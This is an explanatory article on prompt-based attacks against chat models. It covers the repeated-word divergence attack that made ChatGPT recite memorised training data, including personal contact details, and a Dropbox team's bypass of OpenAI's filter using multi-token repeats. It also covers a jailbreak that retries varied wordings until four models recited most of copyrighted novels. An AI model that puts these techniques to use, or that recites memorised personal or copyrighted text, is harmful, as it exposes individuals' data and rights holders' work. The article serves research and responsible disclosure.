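# Prompt-based attacks on chat models and what they show about pretraining knowledge and safety fine-tuning

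## How a chat model is built and what it memorises

A chat model is a language model trained to hold a conversation and to refuse some requests. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A chat model sees most of its training text at an earlier stage, in which it learns only to predict how a piece of writing continues. Prompt-based attacks are inputs that make a chat model depart from its conversational training, for instance by copying out a passage of its training data or giving instructions it would normally refuse to give. Researchers disagree about what these departures reveal, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing something about how the models are made.

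### Pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short strings of characters: often a common word, or a piece of a rarer one. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, worked with training text in which 50 tokens came to about 25 words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. Always taking the likeliest token is greedy decoding, which gives the same output every time; chat products usually draw at random in proportion to the probabilities. The chance that a model follows an opening $p$ with one particular passage $x = x_1 \dots x_n$ is the product of the chances at each step:

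$$P(x \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid p, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

The probability of generating a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it falls quickly as the passage gets longer. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model produces the whole passage about once in 200 tries. At 0.99 per token, it does so about three times in five. A model that reliably reproduces a long passage word for word must therefore put nearly all its probability on the right token at nearly every step.

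The model learns most of these probabilities during pretraining. The developer runs it over a huge amount of text and, after each batch, adjusts its parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody has to label the text, so developers can train on web pages. The Allen Institute for AI has published the whole process for one family of models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining these models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from crawled web pages, academic PDFs and other sources.

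Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the later stages of training, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given half a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model correctly supplied George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Web pages run on like that, and pretraining had not trained the model to stop after producing the answer.

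To turn a base model into a chat model, developers first train it further on examples of good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. The task is still to predict the next token, as the US standards agency NIST (2025) shows in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, but the training text is now a small collection of example replies instead of raw internet data. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare replies and mark which they prefer, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the language model so that its replies score well. Some developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, a method that *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, calls direct preference optimization. None of this requires a new architecture. *Training language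 models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which had the same architecture as the base model GPT-3 and differed only in its fine-tuning on human data. Safety fine-tuning is the part of this later training that teaches a model to refuse certain requests or handle them with care.

The later stages of training, usually called post-training, turn a base model into a chat model and use far less text than pretraining. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares the published figures. Olmo 3 7B had 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion of post-training, or about one post-training token for every 130 pretraining tokens. For SmolLM3, a small open model, the figures are 8 trillion and 37.5 billion, or one for every 213.

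These ratios make pretraining and post-training look more separate than they are. The gap in computing time is much narrower. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about 47 days to pretrain and 9 to post-train, although some of those 9 days went on repeated runs with different settings. Recent base models have also already been trained on some dialogue. Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written-out reasoning in a middle stage of 100 billion tokens to prepare the model for post-training.

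### The chat template and the refusal

A chat model still continues text. The software turns that text into a dialogue by wrapping everything the user types in a fixed layout called the chat template. Special tokens open and close each turn and mark whose turn it is. A typical template contains, in order, general instructions from the developer (the system prompt), a marker for the user's turn, the user's words, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn, after which the model begins to generate. The choice of tokens is arbitrary, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) records entirely different sequences for the same roles in different model families. The tokens work because fine-tuning has taught the model what tends to follow them. A base model has not had this training, so *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tested what sort of speaker a base model would present itself as by giving it openings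 such as "My job is to" and letting it finish the sentence.

If a user types half a sentence into a base model, the model continues it. In a chat product, the template puts the half-sentence inside a completed user turn and the model continues from the assistant's marker, so it usually replies to the half-sentence instead of finishing it. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) identifies this as the first obstacle to getting training data out of a chat model, because the attacker can no longer force the model to continue a chosen text directly. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer still can, because they write the whole input, including the template. The template separates the developer's instructions from the user's words only weakly, since both reach the model in a single stream of tokens. NIST likens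 this weakness to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases by hiding commands in data.

A chat model's refusal, like any other reply, is a continuation that training has made likely. If a user asks for help with forging a doctor's note, a base model might continue with a draft of the note, a scolding from another forum member, or a second question. Supervised fine-tuning adds examples in which the reply to such a request opens with an apology, and each example raises the probability of that opening. Preference training raises it further if the reward model scores refusals above compliant answers. By the end, the first words of an apology may have a 99 per cent probability, and once they are generated, the rest of the refusal is the most likely continuation. The same process applies to models that write out their reasoning before answering, since the reasoning is generated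 text too. Companies often add separate filters, but these sit outside the model. The forged note still has some probability, though perhaps far too little to matter in ordinary use, because the formula that turns the model's internal scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero.

### Memorised text

A model can reproduce some passages of its training data in full. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) explain in *How much more extraction risk do we find* that, intuitively, a model has memorised a piece of text if it assigns that specific text very high probability. Researchers measure memorisation in two main ways, and the difference matters for everything that follows.

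Testing for discoverable memorisation requires access to the training data. The tester splits a passage from that data into a prefix $p$ and a suffix $x$, then gives the model $p$. If the model produces exactly $x$, the suffix counts as discoverably memorised. Both parts are usually 50 tokens long, and the decoding is usually greedy. A passage $x$ from the training data is extractably memorised if someone without access to that data can construct a prompt that makes the model produce $x$. Both definitions are from Nasr and colleagues. The earlier paper by Carlini and colleagues uses "extractable" for what the field now calls discoverable.

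An invented example shows how text can count as memorised by one measure but not the other. A model railway club posted a newsletter with the sentence "The Thornby club meets on alternate Tuesdays above the chandler's in Quay Street, and Mrs Oduya keeps the spare key." Given the words up to and including "alternate Tuesdays", a model trained on the newsletter completes the sentence exactly, so the suffix is discoverably memorised. But an outsider who has never seen the newsletter has no reason to type that opening. If millions of other prompts also fail to produce the sentence, it is not extractably memorised for practical purposes.

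Real models contain plenty of such text. Nasr and colleagues compared the two measures on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model, using about 16,600 sequences from its training data. The model completed 5,010 of them when given the true prefix. The researchers also prompted it with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia until it had generated several hundred billion tokens, and just over a third of the 5,010 appeared in the output. Another 618 sequences that the prefix test had missed also appeared, probably because that test accepted only the greedy continuation. The sample seems to be rich in memorised text. Carlini and colleagues put the memorised share of the whole training set at 1 per cent or more.

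Failure to reproduce a text in a test is weak evidence that the model has not memorised it. Carlini and colleagues tested GPT-Neo 6B on a set of sequences weighted towards repeated passages. The model completed 33 per cent of them when given 50 tokens of context and 65 per cent when given 450. Exact matching also misses some memorised text. Cooper and colleagues gave Llama 1 13B part of a sentence from *The Great Gatsby*, and its greedy continuation matched the book except that it ended with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. The standard test would score that as no memorisation.

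Which passages a model memorises depends heavily on how often they occur in its training data. *FictionalQA* (2025) calls the effect of repetition the most widely corroborated result in the literature. According to a survey, *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023), models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about a thousand times more often than one that appears once. To test whether repeated text is simply easier to predict, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to a GPT-Neo model and to GPT-2, which is similar in size but was trained on different data. The GPT-Neo model completed 40 per cent of them, while GPT-2 completed about 6 per cent, mostly number sequences and stock phrases.

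Each time a passage appears in training, the parameter update makes the model more likely to produce it, but updates from other text can then undo that gain. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, looked for this effect in the Pythia models, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. They compared the direction in which an update moves the parameters with the direction that would make a given passage more likely. For memorised passages that occurred more than five times, updates from other text consistently made the passage less likely, so the model retained it only because repetition kept restoring it. Other updates hardly affected memorised passages that occurred five times or fewer. This mechanism is likely but not settled, because the study used 32 sequences per group and simulated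 the updates, as the original ones were not available.

A controlled experiment supports this. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with and without book passages, biographies and test questions inserted into the training data, each up to 256 times. At the same number of copies, a model trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than one trained on 100 billion, so memorisation depends on how often a text appears relative to the rest of the data. Timing also mattered. The finished model had not memorised text inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it memorised more when the text was inserted only in the last quarter than when it was spread throughout.

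### Jailbreaks and data extraction

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its safety fine-tuning was meant to prevent. A data-extraction attack uses one or many prompts to get a model to reproduce memorised text. NIST classifies jailbreaking under misuse and training-data extraction under privacy, though an attacker can do either with prompts alone.

A jailbreak succeeds if it gets the model to produce a forbidden kind of output, even if every sentence is new. It draws on what a model can do with its training data, which goes well beyond reciting it. Wei and colleagues found that a model trained on many paraphrases of a biography could still supply the person's details, though it had no single wording to copy. An extraction attack succeeds only if the output matches the training data, and the text may be as harmless as a poem by Poe. Extraction also works on base models,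 which have no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat. An attack can be both a jailbreak and an extraction if it makes a chat model recite training data after its developers have trained it not to.

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write out the start of a passage about the BBC, which stopped just before the number of staff, and to continue from there. ChatGPT apologised and replied that the user had not provided complete information about the number. The model had memorised the passage, so this reply did not show that fine-tuning had removed it. A prompt asking for one word over and over made the same model output other pieces of its training data.

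When a prompt brings out text that fine-tuning seemed to have removed, the text may have been in the model all along, with fine-tuning changing only when it appears. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge comes almost entirely from pretraining and that later training mainly selects a style of reply. But the *Hubble* experiments show that further training can destroy memorised text, so its survival through fine-tuning needs an explanation. A sufficiently odd prompt might also just disrupt the model's normal operation, in which case the output would show that the text was still in the model but little about how the model's safety behaviour works.

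## Prompts that make chat models recite training data

Nasr and colleagues published the first extraction of training data from a commercial chat model in November 2023. They attacked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model that then powered ChatGPT. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post that accompanied the paper, contrasts this with their earlier work, which recovered about 600 passages from GPT-2. Anyone could download GPT-2, and OpenAI had not trained it to withhold anything.

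Ordinary prompts extracted almost no training data from gpt-3.5-turbo. The chat template prevented the researchers from having the model directly continue random Wikipedia snippets, as they had with open base models, so they asked it to write out each snippet and continue from there. In one typical reply, the model copied the snippet and then offered to help. The researchers collected 50 million tokens of such replies and compared them with 9 terabytes of web text, a stand-in for OpenAI's secret training data. Only 0.02 per cent of the tokens, or about 10,000, were in passages of at least 50 tokens that matched the web text, which amounts to at most about 200 passages.

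Far smaller open models had higher rates. The rate was 0.031 per cent for OPT 1.3B and 1.4 per cent for RedPajama 7B. It was at least 0.85 per cent for a sister model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation. Either gpt-3.5-turbo had memorised very little, or something about the chat training and the template stopped it from reproducing memorised text. The researchers suspected the second explanation, because larger models tend to memorise more and gpt-3.5-turbo, whose size OpenAI had not disclosed, performed too well to be a very small model. However, they had no prompt that could confirm it.

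### The repeated-word attack

On 11 July 2023, while working on a different paper, Milad Nasr noticed that ChatGPT behaved strangely when a prompt told it to say the same word several times. He and his colleagues did not realise that it was reciting training data until 31 July, when they compared the output with The Pile, a public collection of training text, and found long passages that appeared in both. Other people found the same trick and posted about it in early August without realising what the model was reciting. The researchers estimated that people had probably used ChatGPT for over a billion hours by the time the paper on this attack came out, and as far as they could tell, nobody else had noticed how often it could recite training data.

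The attack asks the model to repeat one word forever. The model repeats it, often several hundred times, and then switches to unrelated text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, the peer-reviewed version of the study, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) call an output divergent if the model first performs a repetitive task correctly, then departs from it and keeps generating. Most of the text after the switch is nonsense, but some of it is copied exactly from training data. The share of copied tokens was about 150 times higher than with ordinary prompting, which puts it near 3 per cent. The figure in the post is over 5 per cent for the strongest configuration.

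Even at that rate, nearly all of the output is useless to an attacker, who also has little control over what the rest contains. An attacker cannot use this method to request a particular document, and instead has to generate a large amount of text and search it for copied passages.

The researchers tried dozens of words, and "company" brought out over 164 times as much training data as "know". Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less copied text even when it diverged. The word also somewhat influenced the subject of the text. Prompts with "book" or "poem" produced paragraphs from novels and complete poems, including Poe's *The Raven*, while a sexual word tended to bring out pornographic text.

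All the words that worked were single tokens. When the researchers asked the model to repeat a word that the tokeniser splits into several tokens, it either kept repeating the word or replied that doing so would not be productive. They had no firm explanation but suspected that a long run of one token affects the model much like the marker for a new document.

### What the model recited

The researchers spent $200 on queries and recovered more than 10,000 distinct strings that matched the web collection word for word. In the 2025 version, Nasr and colleagues reported 27,171 for the same budget. The longest string, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters, and several hundred others had more than 1,000.

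Much of the recited text was boilerplate that appears all over the web, such as copyright notices, alphabetical lists of countries and fragments of JavaScript. This fits the finding that models memorise repeated text best. One of the longest examples is an investment research firm's disclaimer. Sometimes the model combined two memorised texts, such as the wording of two common software licences. 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* traced some of the published examples to CNN, Goodreads, Wikipedia, fan sites and a casino wholesaler.

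The most convincing evidence of memorization the researchers found was an exact Bitcoin address and working web addresses that contained long random codes. A fluent model might produce a few words of a plausible disclaimer by chance, but it could produce these strings only if it had stored them.

The model also recited personal information. In the best-known example, it repeated "poem" for a while and then produced the email signature of a company's founder, including a mobile number. The researchers used pattern-matching software and a language model to search 15,000 outputs for names, birthdays, phone numbers, addresses and social media handles. They then looked up each apparent hit in the web collection to rule out details that ChatGPT had invented. They found memorised personal information in 16.9 per cent of the outputs. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8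 per cent did.

The 16.9 per cent figure covers only outputs of the attack, so it does not measure how often ordinary users saw such details. It amounts to about 2,500 outputs, but the paper mentions information about "dozens of individuals", so many of the hits were probably business contact details or repeats of the same people. In the 2025 version, a narrower search for only phone numbers and email addresses found them in 1,455 of 15,309 divergent outputs, or 9.5 per cent.

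How much more the model would have recited for a larger budget is uncertain. The researchers used the Good–Turing estimator, which infers how much is still unseen from how often each find has turned up so far. In its simplest form, if there have been $N$ finds and $N_1$ of them have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next find is new is roughly

$$P(\text{new}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}.$$

If 60 of a birdwatcher's first hundred sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 60 per cent chance of being a new species. Over 93 per cent of the strings extracted from ChatGPT had appeared only once, which implies that many more remained to be extracted. The estimator gave a minimum of 1.5 million distinct 50-token sequences.

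The researchers thought this figure was far too low. On GPT-Neo 6B, the estimator had become accurate only after 500 million extracted examples, over a thousand times more than they had from ChatGPT. If the two models followed similar curves, ChatGPT would have memorised hundreds of millions of sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. Accounts of the study often cite the gigabyte figure, but it depends on that assumption, and the researchers recovered several megabytes.

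### Other models diverge but rarely recite

When the 2023 paper came out, the attack worked on no other commercial model the researchers had tried. The 2025 version includes tests of 12 open models. All diverged, at very different rates, but they almost never went on to recite training data. The two Pythia models recited it in fewer than 0.05 per cent of cases and LLaMA 65B in fewer than 0.14 per cent. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44 per cent of 3,750 attempts, and 0.35 per cent of the tokens in those outputs were copies. The copied tokens came from 23 documents, and extracting them cost $113. The attack did not work on GPT-4.

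So divergence is common, but gpt-3.5-turbo was unusual in what it produced afterwards. Nasr and colleagues speculated that OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times. Developers have a reason to do this, because a smaller model with more training is cheaper to run than a larger model of the same quality. The researchers tested this idea on open models trained with different numbers of passes over their data, and found that more passes led to more extraction.

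This is plausible but cannot be the whole explanation. Under ordinary prompting, nearly 0.8 per cent of LLaMA 65B's output was copied from its training data, so it had memorised plenty, yet it produced hardly any of that text after diverging. Something about how gpt-3.5-turbo stopped behaving like a chat model must also have mattered.

### How OpenAI responded

Nasr and colleagues sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and published on 28 November, after the 90 days that security researchers usually allow for fixes. By then the original prompt no longer worked, and ChatGPT denied the request when 404 Media tried it. Soon afterwards, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation* reported that ChatGPT was flagging such requests as a breach of its rules. In *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat*, Chakravarti (2023) reported getting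 an error message after asking for the word "dog" 505 times. OpenAI's written rules, last updated in March 2023, did not mention such requests.

In their post, the researchers had argued that blocking the prompt would not be enough. In computer security, a vulnerability is a flaw in a system, and an exploit is one way of taking advantage of it. A website open to SQL injection can block every message containing one harmful command, but others will still get through until someone changes how the site handles input. In ChatGPT's case, the repeated-word prompt was the exploit. The vulnerabilities were that the model had memorised training data and could diverge, and a filter on repeated words would fix neither.

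For the same reason, they recommended that developers test base models as well as finished chat products. ChatGPT would have done very well on standard memorisation tests, because chat training hid nearly all the text it had memorised. The post acknowledges the objection that a base model trained on the open web can produce hate speech, which doesn't prove the chat model will, since the later training is meant to prevent it. The objection seems weaker for memorised text, because a developer who tested the base model would at least know what an attacker could recover if the later training failed.

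The warning about filters proved right within about six weeks. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how engineers at Dropbox, which used OpenAI's models in its products, tested the new defence. In April 2023, they had already found that long repeated sequences in a prompt could make the models ignore instructions. In one later test, they put 16,000 copies of a single token between two questions. GPT-3.5 skipped the first question and answered the second by repeating the same sentence until it ran out of space.

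By early January 2024, OpenAI was rejecting prompts that contained many copies of a single token. The engineers found that prompts with many copies of a two-token string still got through. One such string, repeated 2,048 times, led GPT-3.5 to produce sentences from a software tool's documentation. Another, repeated 12,000 times, led GPT-4 to produce twelve verses of Genesis in nearly the wording of one modern translation. They could not get that wording by directly asking GPT-4 to quote a verse from the translation.

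These results appear to contradict the 2023 finding that only single tokens cause divergence, probably because the methods differed. Nasr and colleagues asked the model to repeat the tokens, whereas the Dropbox engineers put thousands of copies in the prompt. When the engineers did ask GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase, it repeated the phrase perfectly for more than 10,700 tokens before the connection timed out.

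The Dropbox evidence is weaker than the original study's. Breitenbach and Wood write that the software documentation matched over 100 consecutive tokens, but their breakdown gives matches of 11, 43, 21 and 37 tokens in four separate sentences, all below the usual minimum of 50. Short matches can be misleading. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) found that one open model completed ten-token Wikipedia passages from outside its training data about 24 per cent as often as passages from within it. Four close matches to a single page are still hard to attribute to chance, and OpenAI accepted both cases as extraction of training data. But the Bible and a popular tool's manual are among the texts a model is most likely to have memorised, so the tests provide little evidence about rarer or more private material.

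Dropbox reported the problem on 24 January, and by 29 January OpenAI's filter also blocked repeated strings of several tokens. Neither filter changed what the models had memorised. In the 2025 version of their paper, Nasr and colleagues confirm that OpenAI had patched their attack but say that the general problem of divergence remained.

### Whole books from four chat models

Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) later tried to recover entire books without relying on divergence, in *Extracting books from production language models*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 in August and September 2025, when all four were in commercial service. They tried thirteen books, eleven of which were in copyright in the United States.

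Their procedure had two phases. First they gave the model the opening words of a book, from its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue exactly as in the original. If the reply was close enough to the real text, they then asked the model to keep going, often hundreds of times. They supplied nothing more from the book, so all the later text had to come from the model. A run stopped when the model refused, announced the end of the book or reached a limit on the number of requests.

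Ahmed and colleagues measured success as the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in order, in nearly exact passages of at least 100 words. This minimum is much stricter than the 2023 study's 50 tokens (about 38 words), and it makes the scores conservative.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the openings when asked. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the researchers used a jailbreak that sends the same instruction with random variations in its wording until one version succeeds. The results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* were:

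| Model | Variations tried before one worked | Share of the novel recovered | Longest near-exact passage | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no jailbreak | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | no jailbreak | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The longest string from the 2023 attack was about 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words. Here, even the lowest-yielding model produced a longer passage, and the attacker could choose the book.

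Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 are the more surprising cases because they needed no jailbreak. In 2023, gpt-3.5-turbo would not continue the BBC passage, and Nasr and colleagues had to make it stop behaving like a chat model to extract training data. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 recited most of a novel in answer to a plain request, while still behaving as assistants. Any fine-tuning they had received on handling copyrighted text did not prevent this.

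Safeguards can be present even when no jailbreak is used. In some early runs, Google's service stopped returning text partway through, citing its protections against reciting copyrighted material. The researchers changed their requests and settings until this happened less. They also adjusted the settings for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to avoid refusals in the second phase. An ordinary user who asked for the next page might not have got as far.

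GPT-4.1's low score reflects refusal more than memory. The 4.0 per cent is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. When the researchers restarted from the first sentence of each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text across the books they tested. GPT-4.1 also sometimes complied with a request after refusing an identically worded one.

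For the same reason, the table does not rank the models by how much they have memorised. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers chose different settings for each model to get as much text as they could. They tried the jailbreak only on the two models that had refused, so nobody knows whether it would have raised the scores of the other two.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94 per cent of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. In three other cases it reached 32 per cent or more. But in most experiments, across all four models, the share was 10 per cent or lower. Even a small share of a long book can be a lot of text, as when Grok 3 recited 1.3 per cent of *A Game of Thrones*, or about 3,700 words.

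GPT-4.1 scored zero for recitation of *A Game of Thrones*, although it wrote at length about the right characters in the right scene. Where the novel has "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", the model's version has a shadow emerging from the trees. The output evidently reflects good knowledge of the story, but the scoring method correctly does not count such paraphrase as recitation. The paraphrase might still matter in court.

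The choice of books probably made the results look stronger than they would for books in general. Ahmed and colleagues picked most of them because earlier work had found that Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, had memorised them heavily. These books are famous and widely quoted and copied online. One of the less famous titles was *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012. None of the four models got past the first phase with it, although it is in Books3, a collection of pirated books that developers have used for training. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports a similar failure with a book known to be in Llama's training data. Prompts of various lengths produced plausible continuations but no near-exact ones.

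The researchers also tried the attack on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training. The attack failed in the first phase every time. This makes it unlikely that the models were working out the other books' next lines from style and context, though a single book is a small control.

Ahmed and colleagues notified the four companies on 9 September 2025. By the end of November, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat product. The procedure still worked on some of the systems when the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December. It is of little use to people who just want to read the books, since a run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cost over $100. The cheaper runs are a greater concern for the companies, because one extracted three quarters of a novel for $2.44.

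For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, published later in 2026, researchers went beyond prompting. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some books and tested them on others, 81 in all. They reported that a fine-tuned model could reproduce up to 85–90 per cent of a book it had not seen in fine-tuning. Cooper (2026), who also worked on the 2023 study and the book study, rejects that figure in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*. One objection is that it counts matches as short as five words, pooled from 100 attempts at every excerpt. A phrase like "two cups on the table" can turn up in any story about a kitchen. Another is that the prompts contained detailed summaries, which may have given away some of the wording. Cooper does accept the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of consecutive words, as genuine extraction.

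## Detecting recited text and departures from chat behaviour

Researchers who want to prove that a model has recited training data must decide how long a match with a book counts as proof, somewhere between five words, which can easily match by chance, and several hundred, which cannot. They can spend weeks analysing finished outputs, but a company that wants to interrupt a recitation must detect it in the seconds the model takes to generate it. The company needs some sign that the model has stopped behaving like an assistant, whether or not anyone can trace the words to a source.

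### Matching outputs against a corpus

Nasr and colleagues combined four public collections (The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama and Dolma) into a nine-terabyte stand-in for OpenAI's training data. Scanning it all for each suspicious passage would have taken too long, so they indexed it with a suffix array.

A suffix here is everything from some position in a text to its end. The suffixes of "banana" are "banana", "anana", "nana", "ana", "na" and "a". A suffix array sorts them alphabetically ("a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana") and stores their starting positions in that order. Every string that occurs in a text is the beginning of at least one suffix, so a program can search for "nan" by comparing it with the entry in the middle of the list, discarding the half that cannot contain it, and repeating. About 43 comparisons are enough to search nine trillion characters.

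The index was 45 terabytes, five times the size of the text, and the researchers split it into 32 parts so that each would fit in a computer's memory. Building the index and running every search in the study took three weeks on one very large machine. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on a commercial service.

### How long a match must be

One of ChatGPT's outputs contained the words "I mean, it was dark, but", a ten-token string that also occurs in the corpus. Nasr and colleagues thought this match was probably a coincidence. To find a safe minimum length for a match, they compared RedPajama with news articles published after it was created. Apart from direct quotations, the articles shared no string longer than 25 tokens with it. The researchers doubled that limit to 50 tokens and rejected anything shorter. They also discarded strings with little variety, such as runs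 of spaces or lists of numbers. They acknowledge that the exact length is somewhat arbitrary, but minimums of 40 and 100 tokens ranked the models in the same order.

News articles are an imperfect control. A language model tends to produce common phrasing, so it might reproduce unseen text more often than a journalist would. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues tested this on OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data. They prompted it with the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from that data and 5,000 from entries dated after the data ended. Ten-token continuations produced the high share of false positives mentioned earlier, with the Dropbox tests. With 50-token continuations, the model reproduced 0.74 per cent of the training passages, against a false-positive rate of 0.04 per cent on the newer ones. The 0.04 per cent came from a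 single passage, which turned out to be in the training data. A 50-token match is therefore good evidence that the text was in the training data, at least for encyclopaedia prose.

Recited text is not evidence of memorisation if the prompt supplied it. When Cooper and colleagues told the chat version of the same model to repeat passages after them, it copied 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 others equally well. A less obvious case is a published procedure that searches for a prompt that is shorter than the target text but makes the model produce it, and treats success as proof of memorisation. On Llama 2 13B, the procedure succeeds with a famous line by the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but also with a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

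Cooper and colleagues' remedy is to score passages known to be absent from the training data, called controls, in exactly the same way as the suspected one. The score can be any measure of how readily the model generates a passage, such as its probability. If there are $N$ controls with scores $s_1, \dots, s_N$, and the suspected passage has score $s$, the test computes

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + (\text{number of controls with } s_i \ge s)}{N + 1}.$$

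If none of 99 controls scores as high as the suspected passage, $\hat{p}$ is 0.01. The tester claims memorisation only if $\hat{p}$ is no higher than a limit fixed in advance, and that limit caps the false-positive rate. The guarantee depends on well-matched controls, which do not always exist. For example, a tester who suspects that a model has memorised a Sherlock Holmes story cannot get a new one by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as a control.

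A passage that fails the test may still be in the model. Cooper and colleagues also compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, using the probabilities that Llama 3.1 70B gave to each passage. By that measure, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code*. Yet someone who made up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3 per cent of it word for word.

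Researchers also disagree about what it means for a text to be in the training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete word for word. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed about 40 per cent of the sequences. These had near-duplicates or shorter fragments still in the data, or followed simple patterns such as counting. When the researchers also deleted text that overlapped only partly with a sequence, the share completed fell to about 1 per cent.

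Liu and colleagues conclude that exact overlap is a poor definition of training data. Cooper and colleagues object to a stronger conclusion, that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation. They argue that a near-duplicate is effectively training data. The two positions are fairly close. The fall from 40 to 1 per cent suggests that when a model completes a long passage, its training data nearly always contained something very similar, even if a search for the exact string finds nothing.

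### Memorised text that the corpus lacks

Checking outputs against the nine-terabyte corpus gives few false positives but misses a lot of recited text. To find out how much, Nasr and colleagues split 494 ChatGPT outputs into 50-token pieces and searched for each piece on Google by hand. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, compared with 70 in the corpus. Part of the difference arose because the hand check also accepted nearly exact matches.

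The researchers estimated that doubling the corpus with text of the same kind might reveal only another 20 per cent of memorised text. The kind of text also matters. RefinedWeb, at over a terabyte, matched less of ChatGPT's output than The Pile did at 400 gigabytes.

An attacker with no corpus at all needs another way to tell recited text from invented text. One method compares how well the model predicts a text with how far an ordinary file-compression program can shrink it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

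$$\text{perplexity}(x) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

Perplexity is 1 if the model gave every token a probability of 1, and 10 if the model did no better than choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time. Low perplexity alone is weak evidence of memorisation, because a model can easily predict "ha ha ha ha" without having memorised it. The score therefore divides the perplexity by the text's information content, as measured by the compression program zlib, which shrinks repetitive text a lot and random codes hardly at all.

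Three invented passages of 200 characters illustrate the score, which is perplexity divided by compressed size in bytes. A string of "ha"s has a perplexity of 1.1 and compresses to 15 bytes, for a score of about 0.07. A paragraph of newly composed prose has a perplexity of 12 and compresses to 140 bytes, for about 0.09. A web address full of random codes has a perplexity of 1.1 and compresses to 170 bytes, for about 0.006. Only the address is hard to compress and yet predicted almost perfectly, so the model has most likely memorised it.

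Nasr and colleagues describe the score as highly accurate on ChatGPT. Its precision, the share of flagged outputs that were memorised, was above 30 per cent by web search and 15 per cent by exact match with the corpus. But of the 494 hand-checked outputs, 30 per cent were on the web and 14 per cent were in the corpus. If the precision test used the same outputs, as it seems to have done, the score may have done little better than flagging everything. The score can also miss memorised text that is repetitive, such as a song with a long chorus. It requires token probabilities, which users of commercial chat models do not usually get, as Ahmed and colleagues point out.

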